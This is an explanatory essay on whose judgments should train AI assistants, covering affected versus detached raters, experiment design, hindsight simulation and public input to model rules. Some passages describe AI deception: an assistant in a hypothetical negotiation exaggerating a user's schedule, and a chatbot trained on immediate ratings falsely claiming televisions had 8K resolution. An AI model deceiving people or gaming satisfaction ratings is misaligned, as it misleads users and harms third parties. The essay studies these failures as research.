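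The argument for detached raters is strongest in this case, because the two affected people want opposite things. But an ordinary contractor would read only the landlord's account and might not know the law. A developer could follow Coyne's advice and divide the judgment into several questions.

| Question about the letter | Role of the raters | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state the tenant's rights and the deadline correctly? | Evidence about facts | Housing lawyers with no stake in the case |
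| Is it clear, or needlessly frightening? | Evidence about experience | People who have received such letters |
| Does it achieve the landlord's lawful purpose? | Evidence about the user's needs | Landlords |
| How formal should it be? | Extending the designers' judgment | Trained contractors |
| Should assistants help with evictions that are legal but harsh? | Authority | A representative group that has heard from landlords and tenants |

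The answers can still conflict. People who have received eviction letters may find a deadline in bold frightening, while lawyers insist on it because a tenant who misses the deadline could lose the chance to object. Coyne acknowledges that separate procedures don't settle how much each quality should count, and says developers must again decide whether that is a matter for their own judgment, for evidence or for authority. Asking contractors which letter is better overall doesn't avoid this choice, because a single reward score gives some weight to the tenant's fear and some to the landlord's convenience, even if nobody chose those weights.

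## How to measure the gap and collect judgments from affected people

A developer deciding how much weight to give the judgments of tenants, landlords and contractors needs to know how much those judgments differ and how much of the difference comes from having something at stake. Fehr and Fischbacher used a punishment game to compare victims with onlookers who knew the same facts. None of the AI studies described so far made that comparison, but researchers could make it with a dull office task.

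### An experiment that isolates the stake

Suppose two people have to check 40 receipts between them. An AI assistant works for one of them (the user) and negotiates the split with the other (the partner). In version A, the assistant exaggerates how busy the user is and gets the partner to take 30 receipts. In version B, it describes the user's schedule honestly, and each person takes 20.

The researchers randomly assign each participant to be a user, a partner or a detached rater. Detached raters check 20 receipts whatever the assistant does, and everyone earns the same pay. After checking two receipts for practice, all participants read a full record of both negotiations and say which way an assistant should behave. A computer then picks A or B at random, and the users and partners do the resulting work. Afterward, everyone sees what happened and answers the same question again.

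| Feature | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|
| Random roles | People who choose to use an assistant may differ from people who rate for a living |
| The same record for everyone | Affected people usually know more about the case |
| Practice for everyone | Only affected people would know how dull the work is |
| Real working time | People may guess wrongly how a loss would feel |
| A computer picks the version | People might vote for whatever saves them work |
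| The same question for everyone | Users might say what they want while raters say what is right |
| Judgments before and after the work | Reactions to an expected cost could get mixed up with reactions to the actual one |
| Detached raters also see the result | Affected people might change their minds only because they learned how things turned out |

The harvesting game that Weidinger and colleagues used had several of these features but no detached raters.

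If users favored version A more than detached raters did and partners favored it less, the stake would be shifting the two sides' judgments in opposite directions, as in the lawsuit experiments. If only the partners differed, detached raters might be underestimating the burden of ten extra receipts. Some participants should answer only after the work, because people asked beforehand may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Researchers could also add a fourth group who know they will be a user or a partner but not which, to see what people choose behind a veil of ignorance.

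An experiment like this can only involve small stakes. Researchers can't ethically make someone fall out with a sister, and a few minutes of boredom may not affect judgment the way a real quarrel does. They also can't randomly assign people a lifetime of insults, so they would still need to compare people who have had that experience with people who haven't.

### How many people it takes

Suppose 60 percent of partners and 50 percent of detached raters really prefer version B. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that exists (80 percent power) and at most a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.842 and 1.96. If each person gives one judgment, the number needed in each group is

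n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² / (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 388

where 0.55 is the average of the two shares. The three groups together would need 1,164 people. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so telling 55 percent from 50 would take about 1,565 people per group. The judgments after the work need more people too, because only half of the partners will have experienced version A.

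It is tempting to save money by having 20 people in each group judge 20 different negotiations, which gives 400 judgments. But someone who dislikes pushy assistants will mark down one negotiation after another, so their twentieth answer adds less information than a new person's first. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the 400 judgments are worth

400 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 138

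independent ones. An analysis that ignored this would report a difference between identical groups about 25 percent of the time instead of 5. With 20 judgments each, the researchers would need 57 people per group.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, allowed for this by grouping each rater's judgments together when calculating the uncertainty of its results. Repeated judgments are also useful for seeing whether people change their minds, since each person serves as their own comparison. It also helps to use many negotiations, because a result from one set of receipts might not hold for any other dispute.

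### Raters from the groups concerned

The most direct way to bring affected people's judgments into training is to hire raters from the groups that the content concerns. In ModelCitizens, this made a model match the group's judgments slightly better, and in STAR, such raters objected to hate speech more often than outsiders did.

Coyne argues that developers who want evidence about harm need a diverse pool of raters more than a proportional one, because often only people in a certain position can foresee how a decision will hurt them. A sample of 1,000 people that mirrors the population might include only a few who have recently faced eviction.

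Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning" in 2022. A model learns to predict each rater's labels separately, and the developer then chooses which people or groups should determine the verdict, and in what proportions. For an eviction letter, the developer could use the model to predict what six tenants and six landlords would say, without hiring twelve people for every letter. The developer would still choose the jury, and the predictions for tenants would be poor if few tenants had supplied labels.

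Matching can reach affected third parties as well as users, since a developer can recruit people who have received eviction letters as easily as people who have sent them. But although matched raters have had a similar experience to the affected person, they usually know no more about the particular case than a contractor does, and they have no stake in it. Members of the same group also often disagree, as the studies of reclaimed slurs and disability found.

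### Asking raters to take someone else's side

A cheaper option is to keep the same contractors and change the question. Coyne notes that small wording changes can substantially affect people's answers. Raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" have to judge as the designers would, while raters asked whether most people would find an answer offensive have to predict other people's reactions. Many instructions don't specify whose standard to use. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to judge harm by the rater's standards, the company's or the community's. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why agreement between raters is often so low.

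A developer could instead ask raters, "How would the person who receives this message judge it?", a method researchers call vicarious annotation. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) uses it to analyze disagreements between raters who differ in politics and background. This question can direct raters' attention to third parties whom ordinary instructions ignore. The insecticide study also suggests that imagining oneself as the victim makes people give more weight to the outcome.

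The answers are guesses about how others will react, and the studies of targeted groups suggest that people can guess wrong. Such predictions may also be hard to use in training. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), which studied them in American party politics, reports that they are challenging to teach to a machine learning model.

Telling contractors to imagine the other side also doesn't give them missing facts. A contractor who imagines the sister reading the cold message still relies on the user's description of her as someone who let the user down for no reason. Developers could find out where the instruction works by collecting ratings from some real recipients and comparing them with contractors' predictions. They could then rely on the predictions only for the kinds of messages where the two mostly agree.

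### Choosing rules before anyone has a side

People could also choose general rules for assistants before they know which side of a dispute they will be on. This method gives users and third parties equal consideration, because each person choosing might end up in either role. Weidinger and colleagues add that people can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large data set of individual choices.

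In the harvesting game, the researchers could hide which field a participant would get, but a landlord already knows that he is a landlord. A developer could ask him to imagine being a tenant, but that is a perspective instruction, not a real veil of ignorance. The method is therefore better suited to disputes in which people easily change places, such as family quarrels, than to disputes between groups that people rarely move between.

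The assistant also has to decide how a rule applies. The rule "Encourage people to hear the other side" seems right for the birthday quarrel but dangerous for someone whose partner is violent. People behind the veil would have to anticipate such cases, or somebody, with or without a stake in them, would have to judge them later.

### Waiting for the consequences or simulating them

Users can judge advice better once they know what it led to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains how ratings given too early can bias training as well as add errors. A person who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making people optimistic, whether or not they have reason to be.

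They tested this with a shopping chatbot. In each scenario, a customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and asking the chatbot was the only way to learn about the three products. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score was 1.

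When no television had 8K resolution, the honest answer led to a score of 0. A false claim that one did could lead the customer to expect a score of 1 but get −1. The false claim would get a higher rating than the honest answer if the customer rated the chat immediately, but a lower one if the customer rated it after the television arrived.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses one AI model to simulate the customer's decision and its consequences, so the researchers did not have to wait for real ones. A judge sees the simulated result before comparing two chats. In the experiments, the judge was also an AI, Llama 3.1 70B, which supplied 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings instead, its satisfaction scores rose while customers' actual results got worse. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two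 televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two trained chatbots, in ten scenarios. Each person rated the chat on a five-point scale, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chat again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Average result (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
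|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two chatbots about equally, though one left them much worse off. When they rated the chatbots again after the result, the ratings clearly differed. Unlike the studies of flattery and of conversations with Claude, this one asked the same people to judge the same conversation before and after its result, and it shows how much an immediate rating can miss. The stakes were hypothetical, though, since participants shopped for features the researchers had assigned them.

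The benefits extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a general test of truthfulness and privacy, the chatbot trained with hindsight did better than the original model, and the one trained on immediate ratings did slightly worse. The differences in sycophancy were small.

It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to mislead people, because the assistant's words don't affect the simulated facts. But a consistently wrong simulation would still teach the assistant the wrong behavior. For example, if it wrongly predicted that cold messages usually bring apologies, the assistant would learn to write cold messages.

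The method also measures only the user's benefit. A user who avoids dealing with 10 receipts by having an assistant exaggerate may be even happier in hindsight, and so may a landlord whose tenant was frightened into moving out. Developers could also simulate the third party's situation and have someone judge from that side, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

Asking real users again after a month would avoid the errors of simulation, but many wouldn't reply. If advice pleased 70 percent of users and the unhappy ones were twice as likely to reply, only 54 percent of the replies would be favorable. Paying a random sample of users to reply would reduce this problem. Even then, we would know the sister's reaction only from the user's account.

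### Letting the public help write the rules

Some developers have asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a language model online and vote on one another's (Huang, Liao et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample was representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unusable ones.

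A computer sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. The lowest score on the final list was about 0.72, so a statement typically needed agreement from about 85 percent of each group.

Multiplying the shares protects a large group that votes differently from the rest, but it does little for a small group of affected people. Suppose a principle harms 5 percent of the people in each of two opinion groups. If they all vote against it and everyone else votes for it, the principle scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

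Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two lists shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did just as well at language and mathematics. Paid raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

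The study didn't directly measure how well either model followed its principles. Both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so the public's principles replaced only part of the usual training signal.

In one example, someone complained about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line. The public's model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, while the other model declined to judge the shopper. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't establish a general tendency, but it shows that a public principle can change how an assistant treats an affected person who isn't in the conversation.

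In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

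OpenAI changed some rules in response but not others. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists customized political content and erotica among the proposals OpenAI rejected as too risky. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. It has since reorganized the rules around five core values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, so the 80 percent figure may not hold for the current version.

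Members of a public panel aren't necessarily affected by the behavior they judge. OpenAI's participants ranked answers to prompts from a hypothetical user, so they were detached raters, though their backgrounds were more varied than those of most raters. People who vote on a general principle are closer to veiled stakeholders, because an assistant that follows it may later affect them as users or third parties.

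CoVal, which drew on the same OpenAI project, collected people's reasons as well as their choices. Participants rated criteria for what an answer should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. In follow-up tests, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time.

Some of these criteria protected people outside the conversation. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The crowd's main criteria included challenging the stereotype and not encouraging men-only job ads. No one took part as a rejected applicant, but anyone reading the prompt could see who the manager meant to harm.

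CoVal records how much people care, which ordinary comparisons omit. In the full version, a criterion's weight grows only with the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so one that 16 people rated counts only twice as much as one that a single person wrote and rated equally highly. But the shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects dominant views.

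Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, its first to include people who don't use AI. Job losses worried 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day and 70 percent of those who didn't use it. A company that listened only to its users would underestimate that worry. But the survey covered hopes, fears and regulation, not which answers a model should give.

Public input may do little to shape the leading models today. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them meaningfully. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith et al. (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants its models to have and thank colleagues and outside reviewers for their contributions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that a team in San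 Francisco chose the values of a model people use in dozens of countries.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in collective alignment. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public continually revise such documents, which would let people respond to harms they hadn't foreseen. Nobody has tested this proposal yet.

### Who would have heard from the sister

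If the assistant had drafted the cold message in the birthday quarrel, each method would have recorded something different.

| Method | Whom it can reach | What it would record about the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Matched raters | Users and third parties of the same kind | How people who have received such messages react |
| Perspective instructions | Neither directly | A contractor's guess, based on the user's account |
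| Rules behind a veil | People who could become either | Which rule the sister would have wanted a year earlier |
| Delayed feedback | Users | What the user says about how the sister reacted |
| Simulated hindsight, as tested | Users, through a simulation | An invented outcome for the user |
| Public input | Anyone in the sample, including people who don't use AI | The sister's vote on a general principle, if she took part |

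The veil and public input could both have included the sister, but only before the quarrel and only by asking her a general question. Delayed feedback is the only method likely to reveal the hospital stay, assuming the sisters spoke again and the user mentioned it. None of the methods would have recorded the sister's judgment of the message she received.

To get that judgment, a developer could recruit pairs of relatives who both agree in advance to take part. The user would share her conversations with the researchers, and her sister would rate messages from her family without learning which ones an assistant had helped write. The sister could then report that a message hurt her without finding out that the user had discussed her with an AI. But she would be judging only the message, not the advice behind it, and people who agree to such a study probably get along better than most. The researchers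 would also need to ask her about phone calls, since the assistant might have suggested a call instead of a message.
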